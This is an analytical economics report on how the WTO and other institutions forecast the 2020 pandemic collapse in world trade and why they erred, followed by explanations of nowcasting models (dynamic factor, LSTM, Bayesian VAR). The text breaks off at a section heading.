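CPB's *World Trade Monitor March 2020* (2020) came out on 25 May and was the first issue to cover the start of the lockdowns in Europe. World trade fell only 1.4% in March, because a rebound in China, where trade had slumped in January, partly offset a drop of more than 7% in Europe. CPB warned of a larger decline in April and May.

CPB's *World Trade Monitor April 2020* (2020) then reported the 12.1% fall in April. Exports dropped by 23% in both the euro area and the United States. UNCTAD estimated from Chinese and American data that the value of trade fell by about 50% in automotive products and about 40% in energy. In *The lockdown hit to world trade volumes* (2020), economists at the Dutch bank ING calculated that the volume of world trade in April was 16.2% lower than a year earlier. They thought the second quarter would be the low point of the year, unless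 countries had to go back into lockdown.

World trade fell by another 1.1% in May, bringing the total decline since the start of the year to about 17%, according to CPB's *World Trade Monitor May 2020* (2020). Some regional changes were much larger. Exports from the euro area rose by 10.7% as lockdowns eased. Exports fell by 14.6% from Latin America and by 15.9% from Africa and the Middle East, according to CPB's *World Trade Monitor June 2020* (2020).

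May turned out to be the low point. The table shows CPB's first estimate of each month's growth and its estimate a month later.

| Month | First published | First estimate | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 25 May | −1.4% | −2.4% |
| April | 25 June | −12.1% | −12.2% |
| May | 24 July | −1.1% | −1.1% |
| June | 25 August | +7.6% | +7.9% |
| July | 25 September | +4.8% | +5.0% |

Trade had to rise by about 20% to reverse its 17% fall. It grew by a total of 13% in June and July, recovering about two-thirds of the loss in two months. CPB attributed the rebound to the end of lockdowns in many countries. American imports and exports each grew by roughly 11% in July and Chinese exports by 9.5%, according to CPB's *World Trade Monitor July 2020* (2020).

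Trade grew by 2.5% in August and stood 3% to 4% below its pre-pandemic level, according to CPB's *World Trade Monitor August 2020* (2020). CPB's *World trade back to pre-corona level in November 2020* (2021), published on 25 January, reported growth of 0.7% in October and 2.1% in November, which left trade slightly higher than at the end of 2019. A month later CPB lowered the November figure to 1.6% and reported growth of 0.6% for December.

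CPB's *World Trade Monitor December 2020* (2021) also reported that trade had grown by 1.3% over the whole of 2020. This figure probably compares the end of 2020 with the end of 2019. It cannot be the annual growth rate that the WTO and others forecast, because CPB's quarterly figures imply a fall for the year. The annual rate compares yearly averages, and low trade in April and May pulled down the 2020 average, so trade could end the year higher than it began and still show an annual fall of about 5%.

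### The WTO in May and June

The Freight & Trade Alliance (2020), an Australian industry body, reported that the WTO's Goods Trade Barometer stood at 87.6 on 20 May, its lowest reading since its launch in July 2016. All its components were well below trend, and the automotive products index was the weakest at 79.7. The WTO saw no sign yet that the decline was bottoming out, and it considered the reading consistent with its April forecast, according to Scoop's *WTO Goods Barometer Flashes Red As COVID-19 Disrupts World Trade* (2020). The forecast covered everything from a 13% to a 32% fall, so this was a weak test of its accuracy.

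The barometer normally runs about three months ahead of trade, but in 2020 it lagged. The May reading came in the same month that trade reached its low, and the August reading fell further, to 84.5, although trade had been growing since June. Just Style's *Historic fall expected in world merchandise trade* (2020) reports that this was the lowest value in data going back to 2007 and about as low as in the financial crisis. The WTO took the August reading as confirmation of its estimate for the second quarter, which had already ended.

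The WTO had published that estimate on 22 June. It calculated that goods trade fell by 3% in the first quarter from a year earlier, and estimated a fall of around 18.5% in the second. In a statement reprinted by The Business Standard, it called the pessimistic scenario less likely because that scenario implied sharper declines in the first half of the year. It also estimated that trade needed to grow by only 2.5% a quarter for the rest of 2020 to match the optimistic scenario.

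The 2.5% comes from a short calculation. If trade in every quarter of 2019 is set at 100, the first two quarters of 2020 come to 97 and 81.5. Growth of 2.5% a quarter then gives 83.5 and 85.6 for the third and fourth quarters, and the average for the year is 86.9, a fall of about 13%. So even in June, the optimistic scenario was compatible with a very slow recovery in the second half. Trade actually grew by 11.6% in the third quarter, according to the WTO figures in Al Bawaba's *World Trade Volume Picks up 11.6 Percent in Q3* (2020).

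The WTO did not issue a new forecast in June, but it acknowledged that trade might respond less to GDP than it had assumed. It compared the ratio of the fall in trade to the fall in GDP in its own optimistic scenario, 5.3, with the ratio in the World Bank's forecast, 2.6. It also described the other institutions' forecasts as roughly in line with its optimistic scenario. That description was too generous to the WTO, because its scenario covered only goods, while the other forecasts also covered services. If services trade falls by 20%, a 13.4% fall in total trade implies a fall of about 11% in goods trade.

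### How good the June estimate was

The June estimate of −18.5% compares the second quarter of 2020 with the second quarter of 2019, but the first official figure to get wide attention used the first quarter of 2020 as its base. On 23 September the WTO reported that trade had fallen by 14.3% from the previous quarter, according to Trade Finance Global's *World merchandise trade fell 14% in volume, 21% in value in Q2* (2020). That was a sharper drop than the 10.2% between the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009. The June estimate implied a fall of about 14% from the previous quarter, so on that basis it was almost exactly right. Comparing 14.3% directly with 18.5% would make the WTO look more than 4 points too gloomy.

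The June estimate looks less accurate when judged by the change from a year earlier. In October the WTO put the second-quarter fall at 17.3%, an error of +1.2 points for the June estimate. In March 2021 it revised the fall to 15.0%, as Raja (2021) reported in *World trade to rise by 8.0% in 2021, but recovery is uneven*, written for the Third World Network, a development research group. This raised the error to +3.5 points. The estimated fall from the previous quarter was also revised to a smaller one, from 14.3% in September to 12.7% in December.

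Two-thirds of the error in the June estimate appeared only when the WTO revised its data, so economists who checked the estimate in October had good reason to be satisfied with it.

### The October forecast

On 6 October the WTO forecast that goods trade would fall by 9.2% in 2020. Its release, reprinted in EUROMETAL's *Trade shows signs of rebound from COVID-19, recovery still uncertain* (2020), credited a surge in trade in June and July as lockdowns eased. Meanwhile, the consensus forecast for GDP had worsened to a 4.8% fall, almost twice the fall in the optimistic scenario. The WTO thus expected trade to fall only about twice as much as GDP.

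The WTO's October forecasts had missed by an average of only 0.3 points from 2010 to 2017. This one missed by 3.9.

The WTO's economists expected the rebound to weaken and warned that growth could slow sharply once buyers had made the purchases they had put off during the lockdowns and companies had rebuilt their inventories. Their reasoning was sound in principle, because the bullwhip effect would make part of a rebound like that of June and July temporary if restocking had caused it.

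The WTO didn't publish quarterly forecasts for the second half of 2020, but its annual figure gives a rough idea of the slowdown it assumed. In October it estimated that trade was 3% lower than a year earlier in the first quarter and 17.3% lower in the second. For trade to fall 9.2% over the whole year, it had to average about 8% less in the second half than a year before.

Trade was already close to that level in July. CPB's monthly figures imply that trade in July was about 10% higher than its second-quarter average. Applying that increase to the WTO's second-quarter level puts July about 9% below a year earlier. CPB had published the July figure on 25 September, eleven days before the WTO's forecast. The forecast therefore implied hardly any growth after July.

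Instead, trade kept growing almost every month and by the fourth quarter was back near its 2019 level. If the WTO's economists extrapolated the quarterly series, as they usually did in October, they had little evidence to work from, because no earlier slump in their data had reversed so quickly.

Unreliable data for the first half of the year also contributed to the forecast error. The WTO's revision of the second-quarter fall from 17.3% to 15.0% alone raised growth for the year by about 0.6 percentage points. A better forecast of the autumn would not have removed that part of the error.

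GDP forecasters were too pessimistic as well. World GDP fell by 3.8% in 2020, according to the WTO figures in Chamber International's *World trade primed for strong but uneven recovery after COVID-19 pandemic shock* (2021), one point less than the 4.8% in the October forecast. That forecast had trade falling about 1.9 points for each point of GDP, so the right GDP figure might have halved the WTO's error. This source of error overlaps with the assumed slowdown, since a weaker economy in the autumn also means weaker trade.

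The WTO described the risks to its October forecast as firmly on the downside, with new outbreaks and lockdowns as the main danger and only limited upside from a vaccine. The outbreaks came and governments brought back restrictions, but these did not hurt trade in goods as the WTO had feared. CPB noted in January that trade growth in November seemed unaffected.

In March 2021 the WTO partly attributed the stronger end to the year to the vaccine announcements in November, which had raised confidence among companies and households. The announcements can't account for much of the forecast error, because trade was already within 3% to 4% of its pre-pandemic level in August, and goods ordered in mid-November had only about six weeks to reach a border before the year ended.

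### The outturn and the errors

By February 2021 the WTO was suggesting that the fall in 2020 might be smaller than 9.2%, according to Just Style's *World merchandise trade remains strong in fourth quarter* (2021). On 31 March the WTO reported that the actual fall was 5.3%.

The table compares the main forecasts with the outturns, with errors in percentage points.

| Forecaster | Date in 2020 | Forecast | Outturn | Error |
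|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goods only, volume** | | | | |
| WTO, optimistic scenario | 8 April | −12.9% | −5.3% | +7.6 |
| WTO, pessimistic scenario | 8 April | −31.9% | −5.3% | +26.6 |
| WTO | 6 October | −9.2% | −5.3% | +3.9 |
| **Goods and services, volume** | | | | |
| IMF | 14 April | −11.0% | about −9% | about +2 |
| IMF | June | −11.9% | about −9% | about +3 |
| World Bank | June | −13.4% | about −9% | about +4.5 |
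| OECD | June | −9.5% | about −9% | about +0.5 |
| **Goods only, dollar value** | | | | |
| UNCTAD | June | around −20% | about −6% | about +14 |

World trade in goods and services fell by roughly 8.9% in 2020. This estimate combines the 5.3% fall in the volume of goods trade with the 20% fall in the dollar value of services exports, weighted by their shares of world exports in 2019. It would be slightly different if the prices of services had changed much during the year.

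The forecasts of the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD were all more accurate than the WTO's April forecast. The IMF published at about the same time as the WTO, but the World Bank and the OECD had two more months of data. The OECD's small error was also partly luck, because its forecast assumed that there would be no second wave and there was one.

UNCTAD's forecast had the largest error apart from the WTO's pessimistic scenario. That error is measured against a 6% fall in goods trade, a figure from UNCTAD's February 2021 update. The WTO calculated a somewhat larger fall of 7% to 8% in the dollar value of goods trade, which would reduce UNCTAD's error to 12 or 13 points. UNCTAD's autumn forecast was much more accurate. *Trade bounces back marginally in third quarter of 2020* (UNCTAD, 2020), published on 20 October, forecast that the value of global trade would fall by 7% to 9%. UNCTAD later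 estimated the fall at about 6% for goods alone and about 9% with services included, so the October range was within 3 points of either estimate.

Global Trade Review's *Trade recovery “faster than expected”, says WTO, but regional disparities persist* (2021) reported the WTO's later explanation that the optimistic scenario in its April forecast had quickly proved to be the one unfolding. This is only partly true. Trade did recover in the second half of the year, as that scenario had projected, but world GDP fell by 3.8%, which lies between the two scenarios, and trade fell by less than in either. The ratio of the fall in trade to the fall in GDP was 1.4. The WTO had lowered its estimate of that ratio from 5.3 in April to 1.9 in October, which was still too high.

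The WTO later revised the outturn too. By April 2022 it put the fall in 2020 at 5.0%, according to the table in *Trade Statistics & Outlook* (2022), a digest by GJEPC, India's gem and jewellery export council. The revision increases each of the WTO's errors by 0.3 points, to +7.9 and +26.9 for the April scenarios and +4.2 for October, which makes no important difference for the world as a whole.

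Some regional figures changed much more. In October 2020 the WTO expected South America's imports to fall by 13.5%. In March 2021 it reported a fall of 9.3%, which put the forecast error at 4.2 percentage points. By April 2022 it had revised the fall to 11.2%, which reduced the error to 2.3 points.

The largest regional errors were in Asia. According to the 2022 figures, Asia's exports rose by 0.5% in 2020, 14 points above the optimistic scenario of April 2020. Exports fell by 8.8% in North America and 7.8% in Europe, which was 8.3 and 4.4 points above the same scenario. Asia's exports had fallen by only 7.2% in the second quarter, compared with 25.8% for North America and 20.4% for Europe, and by the fourth quarter they were 7.7% higher than a year before.

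## Why goods trade fell less than forecast

The WTO's economists made the April forecast by first estimating GDP and then using equations to turn GDP into trade, so either stage could have caused the error. In the optimistic scenario they expected world GDP to fall by 2.5% in 2020, but the WTO later reported a fall of 3.8%. The deeper recession should have reduced trade by more than forecast, but goods trade fell by 5.3%, compared with 12.9% in the optimistic scenario.

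### GDP or the link to trade

One way to separate the two errors is to estimate the fall in trade that the WTO's equations would have given for the actual 3.8% fall in GDP. The two published scenarios paired a 2.5% fall in GDP with a 12.9% fall in trade, and an 8.8% fall in GDP with a 31.9% fall in trade. Interpolating linearly between them gives a fall in trade of about 16.8%.

| Percentage points | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
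|---|---|---|
| Forecast for trade | −12.9 | −31.9 |
| Forecast with the actual fall in GDP | −16.8 | −16.8 |
| Outturn | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| Error from GDP | −3.9 | +15.1 |
| Error from the link between GDP and trade | +11.5 | +11.5 |
| Total error | +7.6 | +26.6 |

In the optimistic scenario, the two errors partly cancelled each other out. If the WTO had known how far GDP would fall, its trade forecast would have been almost 4 points worse. In the pessimistic scenario, the GDP assumption caused more than half of the forecast error, because the world avoided a year of lockdowns and the deep recession that would have come with it.

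The straight line is a simplification, since the WTO ran its equations country by country and the result depends on where GDP fell. The exact GDP figure matters less. *Understanding Structural Effects of COVID-19 on the Global Economy* (Arriola, Kowalski and van Tongeren, 2022), an OECD paper, quotes later estimates that GDP fell by 3.0% (IMF) or 3.5% (OECD). Even with a 3.0% fall, the equations would give about −14.4%, so the link would still account for 9 points of error.

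### Measuring from the baseline

The size of the error in the link between trade and GDP depends on the measure used. In growth rates, trade fell 5.2 times as much as GDP in the optimistic scenario and 1.4 times as much in reality. The first ratio is too high because the fall in GDP from 2019 leaves out the growth that the pandemic prevented. The elasticity of 4 to 6 that the WTO quoted for the financial crisis has the same weakness.

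The table therefore also shows both variables relative to the pre-pandemic baseline, again assuming that trade, like GDP, would have grown by about 2.5% in 2020.

| | GDP growth | Goods trade growth | Ratio | GDP against baseline | Goods trade against baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO forecast, optimistic | −2.5% | −12.9% | 5.2 | −4.8% | −15.0% | 3.1 |
| CGE model, V-shaped, goods only | −2.5% | −4.8% | 1.9 | −4.8% | −7.2% | 1.5 |
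| Outturn | −3.8% | −5.3% | 1.4 | −6.1% | −7.6% | 1.2 |

The result does not depend much on the assumed trend. Actual trade was 7.2% below the baseline with assumed growth of 2%, and 8.1% below with assumed growth of 3%.

The middle row comes from trade figures that the WTO's economists calculated with their CGE model but did not publish. With those figures, they would have forecast a fall in goods trade of about 5%, almost exactly what happened.

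Some of the CGE model's accuracy on goods trade was luck, because GDP fell further than in the V-shaped scenario. Interpolating between the V-shaped and U-shaped scenarios to match the actual loss of GDP puts goods trade about 9.5% below the baseline. On that basis, the model overestimated the fall by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the equations that the WTO used. The model's headline figure, a fall of 8.1% against the baseline, is also close to the actual fall, but it isn't comparable because it includes services.

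### From services to goods

Lan, Malacrino and colleagues (2022), in the trade chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, tested how much of the fall in trade ordinary economic forces could explain. They estimated an import equation for each of 127 countries on data from 1985 to 2019:

Δln Mₜ = α + β_D Δln Dₜ + β_P Δln Pₜ + εₜ

M is the volume of a country's imports and P is the price of imports relative to domestic prices. D is domestic demand, with each component, such as consumption or investment, weighted by how much of it the country usually imports. The β's measure how strongly imports respond to demand and prices, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. For goods, β_D averages 1.33, so a 6% fall in demand reduces imports by about 8%. Prices have a much smaller effect.

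The IMF economists then put the actual demand and prices of 2020 into the equations. The equations predicted that goods imports would fall by 10% and services imports by 8%, but goods imports fell by 6% and services imports by 25%. Neither error had a precedent in the data, and the same equations explain trade during the financial crisis far better. They did well for goods and services together, though. Weighted by shares of world exports in 2019, the predicted falls average about 9.5% and the actual falls about 10.5%.

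These results also help to break down the WTO's error. With the actual fall in GDP, the WTO's equations give a fall in goods trade of nearly 17%. With the actual fall in demand, the IMF's equations give 10%. Trade actually fell by 5% to 6%. Roughly 7 of the 11.5 points of error came from the WTO's high elasticity, which reflected past slumps, above all 2009. The other 4 or 5 points came from something specific to the pandemic that an economist would have missed even with perfect knowledge of demand.

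The most likely explanation is that people who could not go to restaurants or on holiday spent some of the money on goods. The WTO's economists had acknowledged in their methodology paper that a recession concentrated in services, unlike the one in 2009, could lead to a smaller fall in trade.

Differences between countries give some direct support for this. In countries with more COVID-19 cases, stricter lockdowns or a bigger drop in people's movements, goods imports were higher than the equation predicted. The gap was 3 percentage points larger for countries in the third quartile of case numbers than for those in the first. But the annex to the chapter (IMF 2022) shows that the relationship is loose. The drop in movement, the best predictor of the three, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between countries, and case numbers account for about a hundredth.

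Lan and colleagues point out that lockdowns may also have raised imports by closing domestic factories and forcing buyers to look abroad. Their data cannot separate this effect from a change in what people wanted to buy.

Arriola and colleagues put estimates of how productivity, border costs and government support changed in 2020 into METRO, the OECD's computable general equilibrium model. They compared each industry's output in the model with its output in national accounts, and attributed the remaining gap to shifts in demand. In the resulting simulation, household spending fell by 30% on hotels and restaurants and by 31% on recreation, while spending on electronics, food and communications rose. These shifts reduced world GDP by only 0.2%, but they largely determined which industries and regions lost trade.

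The OECD economists calculated the shift in demand as a remainder, so it includes any error in their other assumptions. One of those was a 4% loss of labour productivity, which they reduced for jobs that people could do from home. The 4% is the average of an 11% fall in output per job and a 3% rise in output per hour, both from a British study.

### Government support

In the V-shaped scenario, the WTO's economists assumed that governments would add spending worth 1.7% of world GDP. Arriola and colleagues put actual support in 2020 at 4.7%, slightly more than the WTO had assumed for a year of lockdowns. In their simulation, this support reduced the fall in world GDP by 4.2 percentage points, to 2.3%.

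Support on this scale made the recession shallower, but that alone cannot explain why forecasts misjudged the link between GDP and trade. The form of the support probably mattered more. The WTO's simulation assumed that governments would replace lost private spending by buying more themselves, mostly services such as health care, which are traded little. But much of the money went to households and to companies that kept paying their staff. Household incomes therefore fell less than output, and people who still had an income could buy imported goods. An equation that predicts trade from GDP alone does not account for this.

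Agence Europe's *WTO revises upwards its forecast for a recovery in world merchandise trade* (2021) reports that the WTO explained the recovery of late 2020 by naming first government support, including the large American stimulus, and then how households and companies had adapted to the pandemic. Not all of the money went on goods. In the OECD simulation, the share of income that households saved rose by about 7 percentage points.

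### Medical supplies, electronics and Asia

Trade in medical products related to COVID-19 more than doubled in April 2020, according to UNCTAD, while trade as a whole collapsed. This probably had little effect on the yearly total. Pharmaceuticals made up only about 3% of goods trade in the WTO's model, so even a 20% rise would have added about 0.6 percentage points. The WTO's economists had also anticipated some of the increase, since exports of medicines rose in all of their scenarios.

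Electronics mattered more because the industry is much larger. Computers, electronics and electrical equipment made up about 18% of goods trade in the WTO's model, and their exports fell by about 9% in the V-shaped scenario. In reality, people working from home bought more of these goods, according to the World Economic Forum's *The future of global trade* (2021), which cites the WTO's charts. If the scenario had assumed steady trade in these goods, its fall in total goods trade would have been 5.5% instead of 7.2%.

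Trade in electronics also grows slightly in the OECD simulation, but this is weak evidence for the boom. The model could not reproduce the boom on its own, so Arriola and colleagues added a hypothetical 16% subsidy on electronics in countries where many people could work from home, and chose its size to match the rise in China's electronics exports.

Other industries did worse than in the WTO's optimistic, V-shaped scenario. Exports of cars and car parts fell by 10.7% in the OECD simulation, compared with 5.6% for motor vehicles in the WTO scenario.

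Demand for electronics helps to explain why Asia did so much better than the WTO expected. In the OECD simulation, trade fell by 3.7% in Asia and the Pacific and by 7.6% in Europe. Electronics, metals and other manufactured goods for which demand held up accounted for 45% of Asia-Pacific exports. The pandemic also peaked at different times in different regions, so factories in one could fill orders that those in another could not. Asian producers met much of the world's demand in the second half of the year, according to Manila Bulletin's *WTO* (2021).

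Asia ships about a third of the world's exports, and its exports ended the year 14 points above the WTO's optimistic scenario. By that measure, the region accounts for well over half of the error in the WTO's world forecast. Asia's contribution overlaps with that of electronics, so the two should not be added together.

### Trade costs and lockdowns abroad

Higher trade costs caused more than half of the fall in exports in the WTO's V-shaped scenario. The OECD's estimates of the rise in these costs were slightly higher than the WTO's assumptions, so they do not support the explanation that trade held up because costs rose less than assumed. Arriola and colleagues estimated that new border measures raised the cost of trading goods by 2.2% on average in 2020, after allowing for how many weeks the measures lasted. The WTO had assumed 1.2% for border delays, or about 2% for goods after including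 the difficulty of sending technicians abroad with specialised equipment. For business services, the OECD estimated 11.5% and the WTO assumed 10.2%.

The OECD estimate leaves out the price of air freight, which the WTO had assumed would be 70% higher for six months. Freight prices lower than the WTO assumed could still be part of the explanation, but they could not explain much of the published forecast's error because the WTO's time-series equations did not include trade costs.

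There is better evidence that disruption to supply ended sooner than expected. Lan and colleagues measured how lockdowns in exporting countries affected their customers, using monthly data on about 300 industries in 98 importing and 163 exporting countries. They compared what one country bought in one industry and month from suppliers under strict lockdowns with what it bought from suppliers under lighter ones. The buyer is the same in each comparison, so a change in its demand cancels out if it applies equally to all suppliers. For example, American demand for German and Japanese cars must have fallen to the same degree.

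They found that lockdowns abroad accounted for up to 60% of the fall in imports in the first half of 2020. The effect appeared in February, grew in March and April, and had vanished by June, although governments had eased their lockdowns only moderately by then. It was weaker where people in the exporting country could work from home. *Pandemic Trade*, a World Bank working paper on 28 countries by Espitia and colleagues, also found that trade fell less in industries suited to remote work, according to the summary in *An anatomy of the impact of COVID‐19*.

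A fall in trade caused by closed factories can reverse as soon as they reopen, because customers still want the goods. The quick rebound in 2020 fits this explanation. VoxEU's *Covid-19 and world merchandise trade* (2020) shows that four months into the slump, trade was 17% below its peak, compared with 6% at the same stage in 2008–09, but that it then began to recover immediately. Exports of cars, electronics, clothing and medical goods, which have the most complicated supply chains, fell by 30% between January and April, while other exports fell by 18%. Exports of these goods also recovered fastest.

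The WTO was therefore right that industries with complex supply chains would suffer most in the spring. But its annual equations could not capture the recovery, because it had estimated them on data that included no recession in which governments closed factories and then let them reopen.

### The collapse in services trade

Services trade fell much further than goods trade and recovered much more slowly. In the second quarter of 2020, services trade volume was 21.4% lower than at the end of 2019, and goods trade volume was 12.2% lower. Spending on travel services fell by 63% over the year, according to the WTO release in Al Bawaba's *World Trade Primed for Strong, Uneven Recovery* (2021).

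UNCTAD's *International trade and development* (2021) puts the total fall in services trade at about 16.5% in dollar value. The WTO puts it at 20%, also in dollars, and the IMF at 25% in volume. All three estimates are larger than the falls that economists obtained from their models.

| | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|
| WTO's CGE model, V-shaped, against the baseline | −7% | −12% |
| IMF import equations, with actual demand in 2020 | −10% | −8% |
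| OECD's CGE model, fitted to 2020 | −5% | −8% |
| Outturn, change from 2019 | −5% to −6% | −16.5% to −25% |

The OECD economists could not reproduce the fall even though they knew the results for 2020. Airline output had dropped by more than half, and the model could not find prices that balanced supply and demand after such a large drop. To get a solution, they had to cut the target for air transport by about 70%.

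Incomes and prices do little to predict holiday travel when borders are closed. The IMF found that services imports fell furthest below the equation's prediction in countries where travel normally makes up a large share of services imports. Telecommunications and other services that people can deliver online did much better.

The WTO's CGE model looks even more accurate when goods and services are counted together. World trade fell by about 9%, to about 11% below the baseline. That was 1.8 times the loss of GDP, an elasticity the WTO's economists had thought too low for a recession. The model overestimated the fall in goods trade and underestimated the fall in services trade, so its total was about right. The IMF's equations were wrong in the same way. The WTO's forecast covered only goods trade, so an error in services could not offset its error in goods.

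### Whether a scenario can be wrong

The WTO's economists could answer that the 12.9% fall was a scenario rather than a prediction, and that a scenario's error counts against it only if the conditions it assumed came true.

The pessimistic scenario assumed a year of strict lockdowns, which did not happen, so its error is reasonably excused. This defence is weaker for the optimistic scenario, which assumed about three months of lockdown. Bekkers and Koopman wrote in December 2020 that many countries had opened up again after roughly that long. Counting the autumn restrictions as a second lockdown, as in their W-shaped scenario, makes the error larger. With six months of lockdown, the CGE model puts goods trade 15% below the baseline, twice the actual shortfall, and the WTO's equations would have given an even steeper fall.

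Governments also spent far more than the scenario assumed, but this does not explain why GDP fell further than in the scenario, since the extra support should have made the fall smaller. If a scenario has enough conditions attached, no outcome can count against it, and it is no use to a government or a shipping company trying to plan.

The WTO presented the figures as more than scenarios. In VoxEU's *Trade and Covid-19* (2020), its economists said the forecast would give policymakers "a baseline against which progress can be measured". The WTO also called the milder scenario "optimistic", which suggested that trade was unlikely to do better.

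The WTO attached no probability to its range, so it is impossible to say how surprising the result should have been. If the WTO had given the range an 80% chance of containing the result, a miss in one year would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, since one result in five should fall outside such a range.

The WTO could not know how long lockdowns would last, but the equations in its scenarios for how much trade falls with a given fall in GDP can still be tested using actual GDP figures. For 2020, they give a fall in trade of about 17%, more than three times the actual fall.

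## Statistical nowcasting models in real time, 2020 and 2021

The WTO's equations turned annual GDP figures into annual trade figures, so they could not respond to anything that happened within a year. Nowcasting models use monthly and quarterly indicators, and economists can rerun them whenever a new figure comes out. The pandemic was the first severe test for most of these models. Their designers had fitted them to data with only one comparable slump, in 2008–09.

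### From indicators to an estimate

In *Nowcasting World Trade With a Multi-Region Factor Model*, Jackson and Rivera Greenwood (2026) used 81 monthly series to nowcast world trade at the IMF and recorded how long after the end of a month each series is usually published.

| Indicator | Days after the month ends |
|---|---|
| Purchasing managers' surveys, United States and euro area | −7 |
| Global survey of new export orders | 1 |
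| South Korea's exports | 15 |
| Japan's exports | 17 |
| Global container traffic | 30 |
| US imports and exports | 35 |
| World trade (CPB) | 56 |

On any given day, some series run up to last month and others stop two or three months earlier, a pattern economists call a *ragged edge*. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to assume that each missing series grew at its average rate. Economists can also extend each series from its own past, or estimate the missing values from the indicators that have already arrived. The choice matters a great deal in a crisis, because assuming average growth keeps the first estimate for every quarter close to normal.

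The target is often quarterly while the indicators are monthly. Jackson and Rivera Greenwood convert monthly growth rates into quarterly ones with an approximation:

quarterly growth ≈ (m₃ + 2m₂ + 3m₁ + 2m₀ + m₋₁) / 3

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the growth rates in the quarter's three months, and m₀ and m₋₁ are those in the two months before it. When a quarter begins, CPB has published none of the five. When it ends, CPB has published m₋₁, m₀ and m₁, which carry two-thirds of the weight. Nowcasts therefore improve during a quarter partly because fewer growth rates are left to estimate.

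Short data histories are another difficulty. UNCTAD's quarterly series for world goods trade began only in 2005 and had about 60 observations by the end of 2020, as Hopp (2021), a statistician at UNCTAD, pointed out in *Economic Nowcasting with Long Short-Term Memory Artificial Neural Networks (LSTM)*. There are far more plausible indicators than that, and an ordinary regression with as many indicators as observations can fit the past perfectly and still predict badly. Every nowcasting method therefore needs some way to guard against this.

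In most models, a new data release changes the nowcast only to the extent that it differs from what the model had predicted, a difference economists call *news*. If the model had predicted a 10% fall in Korean exports, a 10% fall leaves the nowcast unchanged and a 20% fall lowers it.

Few organisations save their data vintages, so most researchers who test a nowcasting model simulate vintages. They take a recent dataset and delete the figures that would not yet have been out on the test date. *Performance of LSTM neural networks in nowcasting global trade* illustrates this with a small example. Simulated vintages have realistic gaps but still contain revised figures.

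### The dynamic factor model

A dynamic factor model (DFM) assumes that many indicators move together because a few hidden forces, such as the world business cycle, drive them all. Jackson and Rivera Greenwood write it as three equations:

yₜ = μ + Λfₜ + eₜ

fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

eₜ = Beₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The list yₜ contains the growth rates or survey readings of all the indicators in month t, including world trade, and μ contains their averages. The hidden forces, or factors, are fₜ. The *loadings* in Λ measure how strongly each indicator responds to the factors, and eₜ is the part of each indicator that the factors do not explain. A and B determine how much of last month's movement carries over into this month, and uₜ and vₜ are random shocks.

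Nobody observes the factors, so economists estimate them with the *Kalman filter*, which repeats two steps. It first predicts this month's factor from last month's. When an indicator arrives, it corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (indicator − predicted indicator)

K is large for indicators that have followed the factor closely in the past and small for noisy ones. If an indicator is missing, the filter updates the factor using only those that have arrived. The nowcast is the updated factor multiplied by the loading for trade.

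For example, suppose that trade growth falls by 1.5 percentage points when the factor falls by 1, and that K for an export survey is 0.4 (invented numbers). If the survey comes in 5 points below its predicted value, the factor falls by 2 and the trade nowcast by 3 percentage points. A survey 10 points below its predicted value would lower the nowcast by 6 percentage points.

The example also shows that the DFM's nowcast moves in proportion to the surprise in an indicator, even when the indicator leaves its past range, because K depends on how the series varied in the past and not on the size of the surprise. The nowcast therefore falls quickly in a crash, but it is too low if the indicators overstate the fall, as surveys can when nearly every company reports a decline at once.

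### The LSTM

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads the data one month at a time and keeps a running memory, cₜ. In its standard form, it does the following for each month:

kₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

c̃ₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

cₜ = kₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The list xₜ contains the month's indicators, and hₜ₋₁ is the network's output from the month before. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1. The three *gates*, kₜ, iₜ and oₜ, set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new candidate memory c̃ₜ to add, and how much of the result to pass on. The nowcast is a weighted sum of the network's output for the last month.

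The W's, U's and b's are the network's weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the difference between the network's estimates and the actual figures. Different random starts give different nowcasts from the same data, so Hopp trained ten networks and averaged their results. An LSTM can represent curved relationships that a DFM can't, but it is hard to tell which indicator caused a change in its estimate.

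When an input leaves its past range, σ and tanh flatten out. A 40% fall in industrial production may then have little more effect than a 20% fall, and if the nowcast is a weighted sum of the hₜ's, it has a lower limit. The network may still be able to predict a deep slump, since that limit may be well below anything in the training data.

### The Bayesian VAR

In a vector autoregression (VAR), each variable depends on the past values of all of them. CPB's version uses 23 series and six months of history:

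yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + … + A₆yₜ₋₆ + εₜ

Here yₜ contains the 23 series in month t, c is a list of constants, the A's are tables of coefficients and εₜ is the unexplained part. Each equation has 138 coefficients and a constant, which must be estimated from about 350 months of data. Without restrictions on the coefficients, such a model would fit a lot of noise.

A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) prevents this by starting from a prior assumption about every coefficient and adjusting it only as far as the data justify, so each estimate falls between the assumption and the value that fits the data best. The common *Minnesota prior* assumes that each series stays where it was last month, apart from a steady drift, and that the other series have no influence on it.

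*Forecasting World Trade Using Big Data and Machine Learning Techniques* (Dubovik, Elbourne and colleagues, 2022) describes how CPB runs its model. The input series include trade volumes and prices, industrial production, retail sales, business surveys, the oil price, shipping rates and semiconductor sales. The Kalman filter fills in recent values that have not yet been published. The model forecasts one month ahead, then uses each forecast to predict the next month.

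Like the DFM, a BVAR responds in proportion to its inputs, however extreme they are. CPB's model uses levels of trade (in logarithms) instead of growth rates, and its prior favours the latest level. After a crash, its forecasts therefore start from the lower level, with no built-in return to the old one. A few extreme months can distort the coefficients when economists re-estimate them, which is why Jackson and Rivera Greenwood left the pandemic out of the data for their DFM.

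### UNCTAD's comparison of the LSTM and the DFM

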